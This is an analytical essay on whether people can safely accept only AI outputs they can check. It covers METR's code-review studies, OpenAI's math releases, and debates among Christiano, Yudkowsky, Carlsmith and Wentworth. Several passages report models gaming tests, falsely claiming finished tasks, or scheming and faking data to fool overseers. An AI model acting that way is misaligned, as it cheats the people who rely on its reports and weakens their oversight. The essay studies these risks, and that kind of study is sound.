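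Removing the AI's freedom to choose among passing outputs doesn't fix a bad specification. If 1,000 of the 1,024 passing programs are harmful, a random pick does harm about 98% of the time, and a hostile AI could hardly do worse. Christiano recognized this limitation in his scheme before he gave it up. He saw that a typical solution to the owner's problem might be dangerous, and wondered whether "almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity".

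An answer can cause harm even when it is the only right one. Many banks protect their communications with a number whose prime factors they keep secret. Those factors are unique and anyone can check them by multiplying, but a thief who had them could impersonate the bank or read some of its messages. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested asking the genie for people's credit card numbers and email passwords. These requests also have only one right answer, and an honest genie would be as dangerous as a hostile one. Read literally, the checkability rule allows all of these answers.

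It is easy enough to write a complete specification for sorting. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, and the program must stop and change nothing else. Hardly anyone can write a complete specification for a tax system. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* admits that it isn't obvious how to turn a request in ordinary language into a formal specification. One possibility it suggests is to define a measure of how close a formal specification is to an English text, then ask the AI for a specification that scores well. But an AI that could choose among the high-scoring specifications would again have free bits, and it could use them to decide what the later checks will cover.

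People can also accept an output if it looks right to them. The computer scientist Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected to this in a comment on Aaronson's post. Someone who wants to stop climate change can ask the genie for a plan that humanity will expect to work, but the plans that work and the plans that sound good to humans are different sets. He suspected that an adversarial genie of this kind was far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia. Similarly, if the finance ministry accepted whichever fifty-year plan impressed its economists most, it would have checked only that the plan was impressive.

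### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to measure how much specifications omit, because programmers often run automated tests on code and also have an experienced person read it before it goes into the project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared these two checks in two studies.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had already completed the tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests to go with their solutions. METR did not show the agent these tests, but ran them on its code afterwards. The agent's success rate was 38%, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers also read 15 of the agent's submissions, after excluding runs in which it had found the human solution online, and judged that none could be added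 to the project without changes.

Four of the 15 submissions had passed all the tests. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

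Passing the tests was a fairly good sign that the code did its main job, but other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. The researchers estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, a third of the time the average task had originally taken.

Only four submissions passed, so these percentages could easily be different in a larger sample. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR's staff judged the code instead of the maintainers. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a copy of the study on a discussion forum, objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users intended and gaming its tests.

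The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), answers several of these objections. Four active maintainers of three other projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark with automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the code.

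Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its code accepted would therefore score 50%. Acceptance rates averaged about 35 percentage points below the models' test pass rates before this adjustment, and still about 24 points below after it. On the adjusted figures, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed.

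Some of the rejected code was only verbose or didn't match the project's style, but some broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the problem at all. The Decoder, a news site that covered the study, stressed that many of the rejections were for these functional errors. Like the sorting program that starts a war, code that fixes one thing and breaks another does its task but causes harm elsewhere, though the harm is milder and accidental.

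METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had one attempt at each task and no feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI code look better than it would have in practice.

Automated tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because programmers write them to validate one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. METR found little of this in its sample. The maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests and found acceptable solutions for only one of 27 problems.

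Half of the passing code was unacceptable because the tests covered only part of what maintainers care about, and nobody has suggested that the agents in these studies intended harm. One reason to expect a gap between passing tests and acceptable work, METR suggests, is that developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can score. Models may then become better at what the tests measure than at everything else.

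### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Formal mathematics ought to have the smallest gaps, and a release by OpenAI shows how far that is true. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. They include claimed solutions to several famous problems, but mathematicians haven't yet confirmed these solutions.

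Only some of the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is around 156 results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that about half of the results were published without full verification. For proofs without a Lean version, readers depend on experts to read the argument and look for mistakes, as is usual in mathematics.

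OpenAI found a sign error within a day and withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, Retraction Watch reported. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying hypotheses in others. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean would catch this kind of error.

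An earlier and much smaller release was closer to what the checkability rule demands. In August 2026 OpenAI published its Astra model's solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) noted that the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the mathematical arguments came from the AI, but that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

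Even a complete Lean proof establishes only that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. If a definition is slightly wrong, or the formal version includes an extra assumption, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different, possibly trivial, theorem. This is the specification gap again, but it is far narrower than for software because a few experts can compare a one-page statement with its formal version, however long the proof is. Techno-Science adds that formalisation can't show whether a result is new or whether the question was important.

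A passed check doesn't make a proof readable, either. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an account from The Conversation of a senior mathematician who looked through OpenAI's release and found a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. The text was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it straight away if a journal had sent it to him to referee.

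## Which tasks the rule excludes and whether they matter most

A mathematician who receives an unreadable proof can ask for a clearer one. But some outputs would stay uncheckable however clearly an AI wrote them, for at least four reasons.

An output's effects may depend on a part of the world that nobody can model. Suppose an AI designs a wasp that eats a crop pest. Biologists can sequence the wasp's DNA and watch it in a greenhouse, but they can't predict how it will affect every other species in the region, and they can't take it back once they have released it.

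The output may concern facts that people can't directly observe. If a bank asks an AI whether anyone has broken into its computers and the AI says no, the staff may see nothing unusual on their screens, but they would probably see the same thing if a skilled intruder were there.

Sometimes everyone knows what to measure but has to wait decades to measure it. Doctors could judge a vaccine meant to protect infants against dementia in old age by counting cases, but it would take about seventy years.

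A task may also lack an agreed criterion for judging the output. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), gives the example of choosing the fridge that best fits one's long-term values. Even if an AI gave a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best, the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values. One commenter pointed out that more computing power wouldn't help. Nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, for choosing the fridge, whereas a computer can count the solutions to a logical formula by trying every possibility, even if that might take longer than the age of the universe.

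These reasons call for different remedies. Better instruments might reveal the intruder, and waiting would settle the question about the vaccine, but neither would show the shopper what to value. Waiting doesn't always work, though. Wentworth imagines a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If any part is faulty, the product fails. When it does fail, the worker who built the backup yellow connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether that part was the cause.

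The finance ministry's fifty-year plan has all of these problems. Officials can't model the economy well, the plan depends on what other governments secretly intend, the results will take decades to appear, and citizens disagree about what "better off" means. If the country is poorer in fifty years, officials may not know whether the plan caused it.

### Yudkowsky's argument about decisive outputs

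Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin*, his essay on artificial general intelligence, that people can't check any output powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Yudkowsky starts from a race between developers. He expects that about two years after the leading developer has an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will have one too. A developer whose AI does only modest, safe tasks therefore hasn't removed the danger. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is also very safe. He thinks people need a "pivotal" act, a single step large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His illustration is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but he thinks the real step would need only slightly less power.

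His argument that people couldn't check such an output goes roughly like this:

1. If people already knew how to carry out a decisive act, they wouldn't need an AI for it.
2. A decisive output from an AI therefore relies on knowledge that people lack. At the very least, the AI knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want.
3. The output takes effect in the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand.
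4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out all the effects of the output.
5. So people can't check a decisive output well enough to use it safely.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records what eight members of the team thought of each point in the essay. One of the points they agreed with most was that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of. Comments on premise 3 were also favourable, although one person thought evaluators might judge the AI's reasoning when they couldn't judge the consequences. The conclusion was among the points that divided the team most. One person rejected it because they thought verifying is easier than generating, and another because they didn't accept that the world needs a pivotal act. In this small sample from one company, people largely accepted the premises but disagreed about the conclusion.

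People often know how to do something but don't have the time, whereas Premise 1 treats anything they can't do now as something they don't know how to do. For example, engineers could rewrite the programs that control a power grid so that a theorem prover could verify them, but this would take far more skilled labour than anyone will pay for. An AI that did the work would make the grid harder to attack without using any facts about the world that people don't already know.

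Work of this kind might not be decisive, but Christiano doesn't think it has to be. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow quickly. Members of the DeepMind team made similar suggestions, such as using AI to help people cooperate or write better regulations. If they are right, the checkability rule could exclude every decisive output and still allow enough useful ones. Yudkowsky would reply that none of this stops the least cautious developer. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics and competition that better checking wouldn't settle.

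Premise 2 is true of many outputs that people can check easily. For example, people may not know the factors of a very large number beforehand, but they can confirm them afterwards by multiplying them.

Yudkowsky has a better example, which he uses to explain how a superintelligence might manipulate people. If someone showed the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, they wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know. But if they managed to build the machine, they could feel the cold air and confirm that it worked. They would have much more trouble confirming that it was harmless. Twentieth-century engineers were in a similar position when they adopted CFCs as refrigerants. They knew that CFCs were neither very poisonous nor flammable, but chemists realised only in the 1970s that the gases could destroy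 the ozone layer.

Premises 3 and 4 are hard to deny, but they apply to nearly everything people do. Nobody can list all the effects of a new medicine or a new law. The weak step is from 4 to 5, because evaluators can often check enough without foreseeing everything. Yudkowsky's own standard requires far less than complete foresight. He writes that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. To apply that standard, evaluators would need moderate confidence that the AI wouldn't kill that many people, but they wouldn't need to know most of its other effects.

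He replies that people couldn't guarantee the safety of plans from an unaligned human who was as clever as they were and was trying to fool them. Medical regulators can tolerate some ignorance about a drug because no chemist picked it for its undiscovered harms. A hostile AI could pick a drug for exactly those harms, just as it could pick the one sorting program in 1,024 that deletes the user's backups.

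This makes the step from 4 to 5 much stronger, but the argument now also needs the AI to be hostile, or at least willing to sacrifice people for some other goal. The first version depended only on the AI knowing more than people do. Yudkowsky thinks AI will be like this by default, for reasons he gives elsewhere in the essay, but someone who doubts those reasons can accept all four premises and reject the conclusion.

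### What a model may know and people can't find out

Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about checking, but he also describes what it can't cover. He calls a fact accessible if people can learn it in one of two ways.

There are two ways to show that a fact is accessible. The first is to check it directly, using other accessible facts. For example, a developer who has trained a model to predict what a woman called Alice will say next can wait and listen to her. The second is transfer. If the simplest model that gives correct answers about some accessible facts also gives correct answers about another fact, then that fact is accessible too. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day may also be right about the next month. The accessible facts are therefore those people can observe, plus any they can reach from these by repeated checking or transfer. All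 other facts are inaccessible.

Christiano illustrates the difference with pairs of questions like these:

| Probably accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| Am I coughing? | What is my immune system doing? |
| How will the senators vote? | What alliances have the senators formed? |
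| What is on my computer screen? | Has someone taken over my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A developer can train a model on the questions in the left-hand column by comparing its answers with what happens. The model may also learn a lot about the right-hand column this way, since Alice's thoughts help explain what she says. But it would need an extra component to put that knowledge into words, and the developer has no correct answers to train that component on.

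*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives an example from astronomy, set in a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. A model trained on a few hundred days of planetary positions predicts later positions accurately. Its millions of weights presumably encode something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off them. If people reward the model for explaining its predictions, they can score the explanations only for being short and plausible, and a plausible explanation may be false. The training therefore rewards the model for producing whatever its trainers will believe, which Christiano calls the "instrumental policy".

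One commenter doubted that the model would have discovered Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the sky quite well with theories that were wrong about the causes, and a neural network might do the same. This is a fair objection to the example, and it also shows that people who see only accurate predictions can't tell whether there is a hidden law to extract.

The checkability rule excludes all inaccessible facts and some accessible ones. Another commenter noticed that Christiano's definition of accessibility requires a model to transfer correctly but doesn't require anyone to know that it has. If a model trained on daily forecasts is also right about next year, next year's events are accessible under the definition. Christiano says he doesn't know whether long-range predictions transfer. Even if they do, nobody can confirm the forecast today, so an evaluator who follows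 the rule has to reject it.

So far this describes a missed opportunity more than a danger. Christiano thinks it becomes a safety problem when three conditions hold:

- People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge a plan only by its accessible results.
- Inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage, so anyone who can't use it falls behind.
- Some AI systems can use it to gain influence, perhaps because they are pursuing a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

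The first condition is easy to accept, because people want to be safe and happy, not just to look happy on camera. The third depends on an asymmetry. People need access to whether a plan would really help them flourish if AI is to help them do so. But an AI can be dangerous if it has access to just one ambitious goal, and almost any goal that rewards gaining influence is enough. For example, information about which plan produces the most paperclips might be accessible when information about which plan leaves people better off is not.

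Christiano supports the second condition by imagining a company that makes every decision with A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different groups of customers and keeps the one that scores better. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its programmers would write code that nobody could maintain, and it would lose customers' goodwill, stop making research progress and get into trouble with regulators. Its scores might still look excellent for a while. Christiano worries that people who rely on what is easy to measure will lose to AI systems that take the whole situation into account, just as this company would lose to one with sensible managers.

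The comparison is powerful, but it doesn't quite fit the checkability rule, because the rule restricts only what people accept from an AI. They can still use their own judgement about everything else. A company could accept only checkable code from its AI and leave its managers to worry about goodwill and regulators. It would resemble Christiano's company only if human judgement became too slow or too poor to compete. That might happen if AI systems were running rival businesses at superhuman speed, which is the future Christiano's argument is about. For a company whose rivals have human managers, the rule looks like much less of a disadvantage.

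As a partial remedy, a commenter suggested measuring how well placed people are to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever their real goals turn out to be. A person with money, health and secure computers can achieve most goals. Christiano agreed that access to this quantity would be progress but didn't think it would cover everything, and the commenter admitted that nobody can observe it directly.

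*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* argues that people should bring more design into AI, since they can't judge a model's honesty from its outputs alone. Machine learning tries many possible systems and keeps those that score well, whereas engineers design most other products, including aircraft and toothbrushes, with an understanding of why they work. Christiano answered in the comments that systems found by search currently perform far better than designed ones, though he would turn to design if search looked hopeless enough. Until then, a developer who insists on understanding the whole system faces the same competitive disadvantage as one who insists on checking every output.

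### Whether checking is easier than doing

Carlsmith is more hopeful that people could recognise many of the benefits they want from advanced AI. He suspects people could probably recognise a cancer cure that worked and wasn't catastrophically harmful, or a good solar cell, especially with help from other AI systems. He means recognising them by the normal standards people use elsewhere.

Cancer cures are a good case for him. Doctors can give a drug to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and compare how many survive in each half. They don't need to know how the AI found the drug or why it works. The trial might miss a harm that appears after thirty years, but most people dying of cancer would accept that risk. An ordinary pill also affects mainly the people who take it, unlike the wasp, which breeds and spreads. Regulators could insist on treatments of this kind and refuse, for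 example, a cure carried by a contagious virus.

Carlsmith himself expects that people would need some evidence about the system that produced an output, as well as checks on the output, in case the system had faked data or interfered with the measuring equipment. He also allows that much of what people want from superintelligence might lie in new fields where no method of checking works.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano makes the broader claim that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. He calls Yudkowsky's view that people couldn't verify decisive contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano's claim fits a lot of ordinary experience, since people can review a paper faster than they could write it, and customers can tell that a program is useful without knowing how to program.

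Wentworth replies that people believe verifying is easier than generating because they have NP problems in mind. That is probably true of NP problems, but it is unsurprising, since a problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to verify.

He offers a counterexample to show that verifying can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. One that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

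One critic answered with the example of someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches high. Checking the height takes precise instruments and perhaps a philosophical judgment about where the pile ends, but the person can ask for a taller pile. A manager who wants a program that halts can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter noted that someone can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, while anyone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm this. The difficulty disappears if the first person also hands over the two primes.

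These replies amount to the checkability rule. Evaluators can easily verify that a program halts if they may reject any unclear case and demand evidence with each answer. This works only when some good outputs are clearly good. Many programs obviously halt, and some solar cells may obviously work, but nobody knows what an obviously good fifty-year economic plan would look like or what evidence the ministry should demand with it.

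Wentworth thinks the strategy also fails against an adversary, because an adversary will look for outputs that seem clear but aren't. He notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers then either. The critic also argued that delegation works as long as investigators have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right when people delegate thousands of small tasks and can punish the cheats they catch, but it is much less reassuring when a single successful fraud couldn't be undone.

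A little evidence on how well people recognise deliberate tricks comes from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly does something harmful. The critic had looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice tricks that were harder to recognise, so not having seen any proves little. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who correctly points out a flaw. The critic suggested testing the matter by looking for flaws that take one hour to verify, then ten, then a hundred. This would be useful, but even a good result would show only that people can confirm a flaw after someone has found it, not that they can do the harder task of confirming that a large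 program has no flaws.

Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, relies more on everyday experience. He claims that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. His examples include a desk and screen setup that gradually makes his neck sore. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to be in the same position as those buyers, because they won't know what to look for.

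Several people disagreed with Wentworth's argument that verifying isn't easy. One had found that research on popular products mostly turned up clever features. Another observed that buyers can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one. The most common complaint was that Wentworth had changed the subject, because Christiano claims only that verifying is easier than generating.

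Those critics are probably right about Christiano, but Wentworth's version is the one that matters for the checkability rule. An output counts as checkable only if the evaluator can check it with an acceptable amount of time and effort. If human engineers would need ten thousand years to invent a machine and a hundred years to check that it was safe, checking would be a hundred times easier than inventing but still impractical. As the AI's work becomes more superhuman, it is less reassuring that checking the work is easier than doing it.

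Wentworth also argues that if people need a new AI system to have twenty properties in order to survive, and can easily verify only nineteen, the last one is enough to make delegating the work unsafe. His candidates for the last one include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI, and whether its idea of "dead" applies to new situations in the way ours does. One commenter replied that people could still learn from the kinds of deception they do catch, and change how they train AI or stop until they understand it better. That might help a good deal, but it depends on developers being willing to stop. Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work, though he doesn't usually expect it to succeed.

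### Where the two sides agree

Christiano and Wentworth largely agree about some high-stakes tasks. Christiano accepts that people can't directly check predictions about the distant future, and he thinks that what they would want after long reflection may be inaccessible too. Wentworth can't specify even the best fridge by that standard. On both views, the rule therefore excludes the ministry's fifty-year plan, an AI's advice on which values a society should write permanently into its institutions, and a judgement that a country is secure when the evidence lies in other people's intentions. Mistakes in any of these could be enormous, so the rule does exclude some of the tasks that matter most.

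The main dispute is about technology and software. In its strongest form, Yudkowsky's argument would rule out a new medicine or solar cell from any powerful AI that might be hostile. Carlsmith thinks people could probably check both. He seems to have the better argument where the harm stays local and people can repeat the test, as with an ordinary pill. His argument is weaker for the software that runs a country's banks or power stations, because an attacker may need only one hidden flaw among millions of lines of code.

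The most important disputed case is alignment research, which Christiano gives as his example of AI work that people could verify. If he is right, people could use AI under the checkability rule to learn how to align more powerful systems, and might eventually be able to trust those systems with some of the tasks that people can't check.

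## Alignment research as a test of the rule

The best defence of the checkability rule is that people may not need it forever. If AI did enough checkable alignment research, people might learn how to build systems they could trust with work that can't be checked. The rule would then have postponed hard cases such as the finance ministry's fifty-year plan without dismissing them.

Carlsmith explains why using AI to do alignment research might work. He borrows the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would do the remaining work much faster. If aligning a superintelligence is too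 hard for people alone, they might still be able to build the MVP and finish with its help.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of using AI for alignment research. Carlsmith is most afraid of scenarios in which AI does the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce.

The plan succeeds only if enough alignment research is checkable, including the last step, where someone concludes that a particular AI is trustworthy enough to write the economic plan. If an AI writes that conclusion, the rule requires it to be checkable. If people write it themselves, relying on research done by AI, they don't break the rule, but they may still be acting on a judgement that nobody can check.

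### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, where people judge the work by a score. An alignment example is training a model to flatter its users less often, as measured by a standard test. Carlsmith notes that AI capabilities research benefits a lot from such scores, and that some people consider capabilities uniquely easy to develop for this reason.

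In "normal science", people also have to ask whether an experiment was worth doing, whether the researchers did it well and what the results mean. Much alignment research is like this. For example, researchers may train a model to hide its goals, then study how this behaviour arises and whether they can detect it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science in physics and biology, because they can run more experiments and check the mathematics. He is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating this kind of alignment research too.

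"Conceptual research" is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, he includes the original 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, overall strategies, and arguments that a system is safe. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record in this kind of work, since they keep disagreeing about the same questions for a very long time.

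A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested why scientists eventually abandon bad ideas, while philosophers can hold on to them indefinitely. A few scientists with good judgement may work out the answer early from indirect evidence, and can then collect more direct evidence until everyone else concedes. Philosophers usually can't do this.

Wentworth objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two results and decide that biology is messy. Wentworth thinks one of the experiments wasn't measuring reabsorption. He expects some empirical alignment papers to have the same fault, though he can't say in advance which ones.

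Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a result, not on how much thought it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. If an AI suggested that one of the neurotransmitter experiments had measured the wrong thing, biologists could probably test that too.

Wentworth then made a stronger point about asking an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea. If the AI names one, he can usually confirm that it matters, but he has no way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that other fields have this problem too. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient neural network can test the design it receives, even though it can't tell whether the AI overlooked a better one. Carlsmith's answer seems right when the overlooked idea would only have improved the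 design, but it is less reassuring when the missing idea is the reason a safety argument fails.

Carlsmith assumes that people will need more conceptual research before they can build superintelligence safely. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP mainly takes a lot of empirical research, and that people could then use automated empirical research to test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. The one exception he concedes is arguing that an alignment MVP is safe, which is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single estimate of the risk.

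### The overall safety assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, is about that exception. It examines a plan much like Carlsmith's, in which an AI called Agent 0 works with human researchers to study Agent 1, a slightly more capable successor. Agent 0 isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If Agent 1 seems safe, the developers deploy it and it helps to study Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. People hand over more of the research at each step.

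Each step ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The developers need the assessment to show a low risk and to be calibrated, which means roughly that about 1% of the agents assessed as having a 1% risk of scheming turn out to be schemers.

Much of the work in an assessment, such as writing the code for an experiment, is "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether it was done correctly. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment also depends on fuzzy tasks, and they describe two in detail.

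One of these tasks is deciding what the evidence measures. Developers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weaker models with implanted faults. Someone then has to judge how much a good score on an honesty test shows about what a more capable AI would do with real power.

The other is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each suggesting that its successor isn't scheming, and all based on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use made-up numbers, suppose the reviewers start with a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the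 chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers show nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or fifty times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory wouldn't bring it below 5%.

In this example, every paper might be excellent and report its results correctly. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would pass all ten and still reach the wrong overall conclusion. The checkability rule applies to each output separately, so it doesn't prevent this error unless evaluators also treat the combined assessment as an output and find a way to check it.

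Human researchers make mistakes of both kinds. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", although the evidence for it was poor. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that people will have more trouble finding the mistakes in AI research:

- Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
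- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under study that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so they are likely to share the same blind spots.
- AI can produce far more research than people have time to review properly.
- Methods for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

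All of these reasons apply even if the AI has no hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with an honest attempt at the research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by Agent 0 and research that everyone knows has failed. The result of an honest mistake could be just as bad as sabotage, because the developers would deploy a scheming AI in the belief that it was safe.

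Bowkis and colleagues point out that models already produce misleading work, especially on difficult tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch most of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become more difficult as people give AI tasks that are harder to verify.

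They discuss two remedies. One is for developers to train an AI on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also learns to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI learns only to predict the results of bad tests. And someone would have to be able to judge the new experiments to confirm that the skill has carried over.

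Alternatively, developers could split a hard judgement into easier ones, as AI debate and similar methods do. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about the next agent. Existing methods also rely on people being able to combine the answers easily, as they can with the steps of a deductive argument. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and no existing method does this well.

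Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could lead to progress. Researchers could choose questions that experts can answer but beginners can't, and see whether a method helps beginners reach the experts' answers. They could hide errors in a collection of papers and see which reviewers miss. They could also ask an AI to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score it on whether another AI can predict the rest of the findings from them. Human reviewers might then have time to check those few studies thoroughly.

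The paper makes a good case that this kind of failure could happen, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is. Its reasons to expect AI research to be worse than human research are plausible, though researchers have tested few of them. The argument about combining evidence seems the hardest to answer, because it applies even if every individual result is correct.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

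In most sciences, people eventually find their mistakes because experiments or real products don't behave as expected. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Charlie Griffin, a colleague of Bowkis at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why alignment researchers may not be able to find their mistakes this way.

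Griffin describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what people care about and how safe the test is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

Someone who wants to train AI to make money has a fairly smooth range of tests. The AI could manage a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then try to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but even a careless company could probably survive several failures. Research on AI capabilities is similar. It may be hard to tell whether a research idea is good, but researchers can eventually see whether it improves a model's scores.

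The most direct test of alignment is to build a superintelligence and see whether it turns on people, but failure would be a catastrophe, and nobody could adjust the AI afterwards. The safe tests are much less direct. Bowkis and colleagues warn about the easiest one, which is to ask experts whether the research looks good.

The fifty-year plan is uncheckable for different reasons. The ministry would have to wait decades for an answer and might not understand it. A superintelligence could show within days whether it was aligned, and everyone would understand the answer, but they couldn't do anything about it if it were bad.

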